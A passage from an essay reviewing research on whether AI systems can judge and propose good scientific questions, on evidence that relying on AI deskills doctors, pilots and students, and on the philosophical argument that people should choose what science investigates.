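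A third method, used by Tong and colleagues, is to train a model's taste directly. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. During training it answers each question several times. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and training shifts the model toward the answers that scored above the average for that question.

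Training raised the score of the larger of Tong and colleagues' two main versions from 69.7 percent to 82.7 percent on pairs of papers they had held back. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6 percent. A pair counts only if the model gives the right answer whichever paper comes first, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

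Judging is only half of taste as Tong and colleagues define it, and the other half is proposing. Their second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of one paper and writes several ideas for a follow-up. Scientific Judge then compares each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of its contests that it wins:

reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1).

Four ideas give six pairwise comparisons, and an idea that wins two of its three comparisons scores 2/3. Scientific Thinker gradually learns to write ideas that win, without anyone having to define what makes an idea good.

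The ideas the model wrote after training ranked higher than those it wrote before, in comparisons of their potential impact. Nobody has carried out these ideas, so nobody has cited them. The comparisons show that a model can learn to satisfy a judge of ideas, but not whether scientists who pursued the ideas would discover more.

### How machine proposals compare with human ones

One way to test a machine's taste in research questions is to see whether it proposes work that scientists later did. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research proposals based on the literature of four areas of computer science as it stood at the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models and compared them with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

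To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues reduce each proposal and each paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then decides, part by part, whether a paper agrees with any of the proposals most similar to it. Rare agreements count for more. If a fraction p of human papers share a part with another human paper, agreement on that part has a weight of −log₂ p. The weight is 1 for a part that half of them share and 4 for a part that one in sixteen share.

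Human papers agree little with one another on this measure, scoring about 10.5 to 14 percent against other papers from 2026, depending on the area. The AI proposals reached 18 percent of that level, or roughly 2 percent in absolute terms. They did a little better on what they cited, at 26 percent of the human level. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

The proposals agreed with human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and research plans. This counts against the expectation that people will pose the questions and machines will answer them, since the machines came closest to the human papers on the questions. But the gap may also exist because problems are described broadly. Two researchers can easily share a problem such as the high cost of running large models, while a concrete approach can differ in many more ways. The result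 shows that the agents can find the problems a field is working on, but it doesn't show that they can find the right ones.

The comparison may also understate what AI can do. The people who wrote papers in the summer of 2026 had read that spring's papers, which the agents had not. The six models also include Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are small, cheap models rather than their makers' best. But the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones, so it isn't obvious that a more capable model would score higher.

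In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) examined whether AI ideas range as widely as human ones. They gave AI agents sets of five related papers, asked for new research ideas, and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. They then used software to turn each idea into a point in an abstract space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The table gives the main results.

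| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers. The difference was only 7.5 percent, but it appeared in all 12 fields except mathematics. GPT-5.4 produced the least varied ideas, and the other four models were small open-weight models. Lack of variety is also a worry when human scientists use AI.

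The distance from the starting papers is harder to interpret. The human papers in that comparison only had to cite one of the five, and a paper can cite another just for its statistical method and be about a different subject. The agents were given all five as their topic, so they could be expected to stay closer.

Instructions also made a large difference. A model that simply answered once had a distance of 0.265 from the old papers, while a system that was prompted for ideas "unlike anything seen before" reached 0.382, most of the way to the human figure. But the second system's greater originality did not bring it closer to what the field did next, since it covered only 25 percent of the next year's common keywords, compared with 33 percent for the simple one.

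The impact figures deserve the least weight. Since the AI ideas had no citations, Tang and Yang gave each one the average citation score of the 20 human papers nearest to it. This proxy is weak, with a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citation performance. An original idea might also have no close neighbours, and its score would then depend on papers that have little to do with it.

Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, but Epoch AI tested some of them that November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Epoch AI's staff set the tasks, so this was not a direct test of question formulation, but recognising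 a key finding is a large part of noticing what to ask next. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for tournaments in which models judge ideas written by models.

### Machine-made conjectures

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a conjecture is a question in a standard form. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had one model write problems in differential geometry and another criticise them, in a loop that ended when the critic raised no more objections. Both models had instructions on what makes a problem good, with the Riemann hypothesis as one of the examples. The system produced 665 problems across 200 research directions. Chen and Jiang report that many were unknown to experts and worth studying, but do not say how many. They also admit that the problems are "not so exciting" and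 none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, a simple statement about three-dimensional shapes that occupied topologists for a century.

Even novelty is hard to confirm. The first problem that Chen and Jiang present concerns exotic spheres, which have the overall shape of an ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure, so that calculus works differently on them. Part of the problem is whether an exotic sphere can be a soul, the compact core of certain infinite spaces that never curve negatively. It can, because in 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer constructed a seven-dimensional exotic sphere that nowhere curves negatively, and combining that sphere with a straight line gives a space of the required kind. Their result does not settle which exotic spheres and which dimensions are possible, and that may be a good question. But neither the generator nor the critic had removed the already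 answered part from this showcase problem.

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their method on 30 papers. For each paper, an agent that compared theorems and an agent with no prescribed method each wrote one conjecture, and three AI judges chose between them. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the comparing agent's conjecture in 63 percent of cases. They rated its conjectures more significant, ambitious and insightful but less plausible. An expert mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and did not know which agent had produced which conjecture, preferred the comparing agent's conjecture for 8 of them.

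The trade-off makes sense, since bold conjectures are more likely to be false. But the evidence that the method helps is thin. A result of eight out of twelve could easily be luck. When Kambhamettu and colleagues count each paper once instead of treating the three judges as independent, the overall preference is no longer statistically significant. Because both conjectures in each pair came from AI, the experiment doesn't show how either compares with what the expert would have proposed.

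Other projects avoid the question of taste by using checks a computer can run. Wong and colleagues set out to find "the next Riemann hypothesis" and produced 20 candidates, all well-formed statements in Lean. Lean's search tool could not settle any of them directly from Lean's library, and an automatic procedure could not prove any. But a pointless claim about how many primes lie in some distant interval would probably pass the same checks.

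*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires more of a conjecture. Its agents develop each statement together with a partial argument for or against it, and name the gap that remains. If the argument settles the matter, the statement no longer counts as an open problem, and if the argument achieves nothing, the agents revise or drop the statement. Long and colleagues constructed 100 problems this way and report that they are challenging for current automated provers. Naming the gap is useful because it shows a mathematician where the difficulty lies before starting work. It does not show whether the answer is important, and the system relies on the opinions of its critic agents for that.

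### Whether the measures capture taste

A human mathematician can judge whether one of these conjectures is interesting, but turning such judgments into a test is hard. The First Proof project has so far examined only proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider discovering interesting conjectures at least as important as proving them, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure an AI system's ability to discover them.

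The existing tests mostly reward agreement with what a field already likes. Scientific Judge, for example, compared a paper on an algorithm for training AI models with a paper on generating training data. It correctly predicted that the first would have more citations, on the grounds that algorithms stay in use while methods for making data change quickly. A shrewd scientist knows this sort of thing, but it is a judgement about the popularity of topics, and a scientist could make it without knowing whether the algorithm was any good.

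Riemann's 1859 paper would have done badly on such tests, because mathematicians made little progress with it until the 1890s. In an IdeaTaste test on the number theory of the early 1860s, a proposal to study the zeros of the zeta function would have matched almost nothing, and a judge trained on citations from that decade would have had little evidence in its favour. Tong and colleagues' formal definition of impact avoids this problem by adding up expected citations over the whole future, but a model can learn only from the citations that papers have received so far. Hume's standard also depended on qualified judges, whereas anyone who publishes a paper can add a citation.

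A defender of these measures can reply that human scientists follow fashion too, and that most good research in any year resembles other research from that year. There is also some evidence that most of the AI proposals whose ideas match no human paper are not overlooked good ideas. When experts reviewed proposals and papers for Zhong and colleagues without knowing their origin, the AI proposals fell furthest behind in expected chance of success, and the unmatched ones did worst of all. These reviews cannot rule out rare exceptions, because today's experts would also mark down an idea ahead of its time.

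The record may also contain more than one kind of taste in research ideas. For *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate model to predict each rater's preferences. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings correctly predicted the second researcher's choices between pairs of ideas 75 percent of the time. Models trained on the AI raters' ratings did so only 46 to 62 percent of the time. Two of the AI raters were so alike that a model trained on either one predicted the other's choices with about 91 percent accuracy.

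Two people are a very small sample, and the models trained on AI ratings had also seen summaries of the literature, which the others had not. Still, the result is a reason for caution about every study here that uses AI models to judge which idea is better. The study also gives the learning argument some support, because models trained on the researchers' own ratings predicted their choices 77 and 80 percent of the time. A machine can therefore partly learn even an individual's taste. Generating ideas to suit that taste was less successful. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model to write ideas for each researcher, the two preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an old model by then, in 19 and 17 cases out of 30, and either result could be due to chance.

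The obvious way to judge the machine's questions is to pursue them, which is slow but can change how they are rated. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which ideas from AI models had an advantage at first, but the advantage shrank once researchers carried the ideas out.

The Free Press Journal reported in *It's Soon* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The result could be judged immediately, because we already know that the theory succeeded. The test would apply Klainerman's challenge about the step from Newton to Einstein directly to a machine. Unlike a test based on citations from 1912, it would also reward an idea that broke with most of the physics of its day.

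A success would show different things depending on the testers' prompt. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. If the testers ask for a theory of gravity that fits these facts and agrees with special relativity, they have noticed, stated and chosen the problem for the machine, and a success would show problem solving, though of a kind that requires new concepts. To test question formulation, they would have to give the system the physics of 1911, ask only what deserves attention, and see whether it picks out gravity from everything else that puzzled physicists at the time.

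## The case that people lose the ability to ask

Working with AI may change how well people ask questions, but both the scarcity argument and the prediction that machines will learn to ask good questions assume that this skill will stay the same. If AI makes scientists worse at posing questions, good questions may become scarce, as Kelly predicted, and people may no longer be able to supply them.

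The argument is that people keep a skill by practising it, and they lose that practice when a machine does the work. Posing research questions is such a skill, so on this view scientists who hand their work to AI will gradually get worse at it (deskilling), and students who have AI from the start will never get good at it (never-skilling).

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) defend the claim that asking is a practised skill. They count deciding which problems are worth investigating as part of thinking. They argue that researchers develop this judgement by attempting, failing and revising alongside colleagues who challenge how they frame problems. Much of the resulting knowledge is tacit, so reading finished papers cannot replace the practice, just as looking at finished paintings does not teach anyone to paint. An assistant that does the attempting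 and revising for a learner may therefore stop the learner from developing the skill.

Whether people lose the ability to ask depends on what AI takes over. In the OpenAI study of academic scientists, those developing a specific question usually supplied it themselves, so they were still practising asking. Their ability would decline only if they also left the asking to AI, or if people learn to ask good questions by solving problems, which is a separate issue. The more general claims, that skills need practice and that automation removes that practice, are easier to test, because other fields automated long before research did.

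### Doctors who work with AI on some days

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have become used to such a system perform without it.

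Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

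A loss of this size within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone explains it. Another possible cause is workload, since busier doctors may look less carefully. Going by the study's figures, the doctors performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, even excluding the first 100 at each centre after AI was introduced.

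Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list further objections. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the workload explanation. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69).

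Margondai and colleagues also doubt that the doctors really lost skill, because the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly decline. This objection is only partly right. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. If the doctors were missing more adenomas, the additional ones seem to have been less advanced.

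*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

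| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make finding a polyp more likely, and the gain disappears after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill from having used AI.

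The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps for them. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear may need a while to start searching the whole screen again, which would be more a bad habit than a lost ability.

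However, the Norwegian trial is weak evidence that experts are safe. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The 95 percent confidence interval is also wide. At its unfavourable end, the experienced doctors' detection rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as much as in Poland.

The Polish result has received much attention, but there is little other direct evidence on deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found such evidence only in that study. The study's researchers, replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, described it as generating a hypothesis and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

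### Pilots and the skill of noticing

Aviation has used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which tells the pilot which control movements to make) switched off. Even so, the pilots could still scan the instruments and steer the aircraft by hand reasonably well.

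The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that computers usually did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. All 16 had learned to navigate with older radio equipment, but none had practised this recently. Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the loss is an inference from their training rather than a direct observation.

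Posing a question starts with noticing that something needs explaining, and the test of instrument failures is probably the closest that research on automation has come to studying that step. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of failures. They then introduced errors into the pilot's heading indicator and altimeter, and finally blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading was wrong. A pilot could discover the problem only by finding a reading odd and checking it against the others. Scientists also get no alarm when a result is odd. The analogy is limited because a pilot knows what the instruments ought to show, while a scientist often has to work out what to expect.

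The pilots' performance on these thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered when automation was on. In the simulator, they had thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7 percent of the time when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Casner and colleagues conclude that whether pilots retain their thinking skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. If the same is true in research, a scientist who follows an AI system's work closely and keeps wondering about it will lose less of the ability to ask questions than one who waits for the result.

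Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that shows the same contrast. Pilots who had trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Posing a research question has more in common with these mental skills than with steering.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) report in *Flying the Needles* that even steering suffers from too little practice. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than the time since flight school did. This is good evidence that skills need practice, but weaker evidence about automation itself, because the study compared pilots by fleet and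 rank.

### People who are still learning

A person who never learned a skill shows no decline in it, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing learners who had AI with learners who did not. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known comparison, from high-school mathematics, in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Students who practised with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on the exam, which everyone took unaided. The students who had used ChatGPT also did not realise they had learned less.

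Two other experiments give similar evidence. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports Shen and Tamkin's finding that AI assistance can weaken programmers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, though programmers who stayed mentally engaged while using the AI still learned. Liu and colleagues found that AI help with mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension improved people's results in the short run but made them less persistent and worse at working alone afterwards. The loss of persistence may matter most for research, because scientists often discover that a problem is the wrong one only after being stuck on it for some time. Someone who gives up or asks for the answer early doesn't work on the problem long enough to find this out.

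Wu and colleagues gave 124 adults a logic puzzle in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked unaided for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help and a control group could not, and then unaided again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lost the participant a fraction of a point. The penalty was nearly twice as large for one group as for another.

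All three groups got better at the puzzles. From the first phase to the last, the control group gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66, and the group with cheap help 1.32. Never-skilling predicts this order, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the control group and the cheap-help group was statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the last phase, the cheap-help group was slower, but the groups were equally accurate.

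Participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of times they asked made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for this share and initial ability. Working alone may not have caused the improvement, because participants chose how long to try. Those who enjoyed the puzzles may have both tried for longer and learned more.

Learning with AI can also go well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI that marks polyps later performed better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so this may be luck. But the AI might help because a box around a polyp shows trainees what to look for and they still have to look, whereas a student who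 receives the full solution to an exercise can copy it without thinking.

In science, never-skilling would start with graduate students. A supervisor often gives a new doctoral student an open but manageable problem. Over months of solving it, the student also learns which approaches fail and which unanswered questions deserve their own projects. Problems of this size are the ones AI is now most likely to solve, as the First Proof results suggest for mathematics.

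Schools can cope with machines solving the easier problems better than universities can. A pupil can learn from an exercise that thousands of people have already solved, but a doctoral student is supposed to produce something new, and a problem that a machine has solved is no longer new. A supervisor who needs a result soon also has less reason to give a beginner a problem that a machine could solve. Students could move to harder problems or start posing their own questions earlier, but it is unclear whether they can do either well without the apprenticeship that the easier problems used to provide.

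### Studies of asking itself

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) examined how people direct an inquiry, which is closer to posing questions than detecting polyps or solving puzzles is. It randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search. The Google users had to turn off the AI summaries that appear above the search results. Each morning, everyone received a subtopic, spent at least ten minutes on it, and then described in a diary how they had gone about it. The table shows how often certain behaviours appeared in the diary entries.

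| Behaviour | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Following up on one's own initiative | 37% | 28% |
| Selecting information by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

ChatGPT users often tailored their first question to themselves. One gave a rough height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, while a Google user asked what was recommended for a balanced meal. ChatGPT's replies also influenced the direction of the inquiry. When one participant asked about the right amounts of nutrients, ChatGPT supplied a meal plan and offered to add a grocery list. Some users complained that they had too little control over what they learned.

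The difference in browsing is the most worrying for question formulation, because people who browse come across things they had not thought to ask about. The other differences are harder to judge. A narrow question is not necessarily a bad one, since research questions should be specific. ChatGPT users also followed up on their own initiative somewhat more often. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements, because the counts depend on what people chose to write down.

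The ChatGPT users scored lower on the final knowledge test, averaging 11.62 points against 12.86, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.069 is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would roughly double it. The differences were clearer on two of the questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. For example, 95 percent of Google users could interpret a nutrition label at the end, compared with 57 percent of ChatGPT users, although the groups had started out about equal. These comparisons were exploratory, and only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users finished the study. The two groups of finishers may have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

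These participants were in a very different position from a scientist choosing a research question. They did not choose their topic or even the day's subtopic, and the answers they needed were already on the web. Mittal and colleagues also did not test whether anyone asked worse questions after the eight days than before. The experiment suggests that people inquire differently when they use ChatGPT, but it does not show whether the change lasts.

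An experiment in four French schools tested whether pupils can tell a good question from a bad one. The 63 pupils, aged 14 or 15, each used ChatGPT to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a picture and a suggested question, but half of the suggested questions left out information that ChatGPT needed to solve the problem. In a problem about the oldest fossils, for instance, a poorly specified question could lead to a general answer about how deep fossils lie, which didn't help with the fossils in the exercise.

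The researchers measured the pupils' judgement with an index called d′, which compares how often people accept good questions with how often they accept bad ones. The pupils averaged 0.19, which was not significantly better than the 0 expected from guessing. A pupil with that score and no general tendency to accept or reject questions would accept about 54 percent of the good ones and 46 percent of the bad ones. They were no better at judging ChatGPT's answers. After an unsatisfactory answer, they asked a further question only 8 percent of the time. On average they solved about half of the problems, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve every one.

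Pupils who reported knowing more about AI and using it more were worse at recognising good questions, with a correlation of −0.30. Using AI may weaken the ability to ask, but pupils who find it difficult to put a question well may also turn to ChatGPT more often, and familiarity with AI may make people overconfident. Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have asked better questions if they had never had it.

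These pupils were also working on questions somebody else had set. They had to put a known problem into words so that a machine could answer it, which is part of stating a question but not of noticing or choosing one. Creative tasks may be closer to what scientists do, since coming up with ideas has more in common with posing questions than doing fractions does. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which help from a language model on creative tasks made people less creative when they later worked alone. But a person can be creative without being able to judge which idea deserves three years of work.

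Nobody seems to have measured directly whether scientists who use AI become worse at choosing research questions. A study would have to collect questions that scientists pose without AI before and after a long period of using it, do the same for scientists who do not use it, and have experts rate all the questions without knowing where they came from. This would be slow, and the ratings might not predict which questions turn out to be fruitful. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) finds that even for simpler abilities, studies have not established a decline that persists after people stop using AI.

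### Whether using AI is practice in asking

One reply to the argument is that AI gives people more practice in asking than they ever had before, because using a chatbot requires asking it things. The evidence offered for this includes an analysis of nearly 130,000 questions that more than 8,600 students asked an AI study tool in a digital biology textbook. Hendriksen, in *What 130,000 Student Questions to AI Reveal About Critical Thinking*, describes the analysis as an encouraging sign that students use AI to build their critical thinking.

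Hendriksen works for the education company Pearson, which carried out the analysis and has since used it to develop another AI feature. About 80 percent of the questions concerned basic knowledge, such as the types of light microscopy, and another 20 percent involved analysis or something more demanding. One student asked what would happen if the lysosome, the part of a cell that breaks down waste, were not in its own compartment. A student who might have hesitated to ask such a good question in a lecture can type it into a study tool without embarrassment.

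But the analysis doesn't show that students ask more questions than they used to, or better ones. The total comes to about 15 questions per student, and Hendriksen reports no figures for students without the tool. More practice would not necessarily improve their judgement anyway, because people learn from practice when they find out how well they have done. A good supervisor tells a student when a question is dull or already settled, whereas a chatbot will usually just answer it. Most of the French pupils did not notice when their question had produced a useless answer, so even failure gave them little feedback.

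### Whether earlier tools did any harm

Another reply is that people have handed over skills to machines many times without harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because people stop using their devices as their cognition declines. They also mention Plato's worry about writing, which few people would now share.

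Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps may do better at exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. On this view, losing a skill is harmful only if people will need it when the machine is unavailable or misleading. The same could be true of a scientist who forgets how to do routine statistics and spends the time saved thinking about what to study.

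Earlier tools have a mixed record. Margondai and colleagues note that people who habitually use satellite navigation have worse spatial memory, which also declines faster, and Casner's results complicate van de Sande and colleagues' comparison with autopilots. More importantly, a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be different because it takes over composing thoughts, while earlier tools took over storage and calculation. They consider this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

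How the comparison applies to research depends on which tasks scientists hand over to AI. A scientist who lets AI run the analyses is much like the student with the calculator, but one who asks AI what to work on next has handed over choosing questions, the task that reallocation was supposed to leave for people. Losing that skill may or may not be harmful, depending on whether anyone still needs it, for example to supervise AI research agents.

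### Designing tools that preserve practice

If some of the loss comes from how people use AI, better design might prevent it. The usual approach is to restrict the AI. The high-school students whose tutor gave hints and withheld solutions avoided the drop in exam results, and several companies now offer similar study modes. But restrictions can discourage weaker students, and anyone who wants the answer can open another chatbot.

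Maier and colleagues tested whether people would choose to do more of the work themselves. In the experiment, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. Most of them practised with an AI assistant that suggested how to approach each exercise and gave the complete answer only if they asked for it. Some of these people also received feedback between exercises on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, along with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Some could earn points for independence. A correct answer earned 10 points without AI or with only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

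The feedback cut the odds that people would request a complete answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised their odds of success on the test (an odds ratio of 1.51). Effects of this size would lower the share of times someone requests the answer from half to about a third, and raise a test score from 50 percent to about 60 percent. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome. The feedback result is encouraging because it suggests that people who lean on AI too much may do so partly because they don't notice what they lose by it.

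Fractions are a convenient case because the software can count how many answers a learner requests, and a short test can then measure what the learner can do. It would be easy to tell a scientist that eight of their last ten projects had started from an AI system's suggestion, but much harder to determine whether their own judgement had suffered. Maier and colleagues mention a design that may suit research better. In a creativity task, a language model asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of supplying ideas. The ideas remained as good and people felt that the ideas were their own, but the work took more effort.

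Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors have regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well they perform with and without it. Members of a research group could similarly write down the questions they would pursue before they consult an AI system, and return to their lists a few years later. Students would get practice, and their supervisors would have some record of whether their judgement was improving. This would take little effort, but people may skip it because asking the AI first is easier.

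## The case that people should choose the questions whatever machines can do

Some philosophers and scientists think that people should decide what science investigates even if an AI system would decide better. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would help, because the decision belongs to the patient. This view is about who has the authority to choose, so it can't be settled by evidence about who is able to choose well, including the evidence that machines can propose worthwhile questions.

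The fullest defence of this view is *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, by Hoda Heidari, a machine-learning researcher, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly without explaining why the answer is correct. People would be right to use its vaccines and proofs, but somebody would still have to decide what to ask it. Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so further progress in AI cannot refute their argument.

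Heidari and Mohseni start from the premise that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. They add that a question's importance depends on what people value. People form their values partly by deliberating with one another, so predicting what they would decide cannot replace letting them decide. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that accountable people should choose the questions, even where AI would choose better.

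They define durable, collective understanding as a community's ability to explain, predict and contest claims about the world together, and to teach its successors to do so. An archive of correct findings that nobody can explain would not qualify. They value such understanding for its own sake and because people who understand a system can notice when it fails. Their third reason is that a society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and they base their case for human choice of questions on this reason. Someone who wants cures from science and doesn't care whether anyone understands them could still agree that people should decide which diseases to cure first.

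### Why the facts do not decide which questions matter

The premise that importance depends on human values comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argues in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013) that a question's significance depends on people's aims, values and social organisation. In *Regarding scientific significance*, Magnus (2008) explains why it is hard to defend the alternative view that some truths are important regardless of anyone's interests. A truth isn't significant just because it leads to further truths, since it might only help someone to catalogue trivia. The further truths must be significant too, and their significance then needs its own explanation. Counting the truths that an inquiry produces doesn't help either, because almost any inquiry could produce infinitely many.

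Kitcher proposes instead that one question can inherit its significance from another. Magnus illustrates this with syphilis. Before researchers discovered the bacterium that causes it, they studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might be a clue to the cause. The cause mattered because people want to be healthy. After the discovery, the question about climate lost its importance, although it still had a true answer. Each such chain of questions ends in a practical purpose or in plain curiosity, such as a child's curiosity about dinosaurs.

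An AI system might trace such chains much better than people can, for instance by working out which experiments are relevant to which diseases. But it would still have to start from something that somebody cares about.

Because people care about different things, Kitcher proposes a way to weigh their concerns, an ideal he calls well-ordered science. Representatives of every point of view, including those of future generations, learn from experts what is known and what further research might achieve. They correct their factual mistakes and then look for the research plan that best advances everyone's projects. The significant questions are the ones on that plan. Kitcher does not want to put research to a vote among the uninformed, which he agrees could become a "tyranny of ignorance". His ideal leaves room for pure research, because the representatives might agree that enough people want to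 know the answer to a purely theoretical question. They would leave some questions alone, such as how to build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon from ingredients that anyone can buy.

### A forecast and a vote

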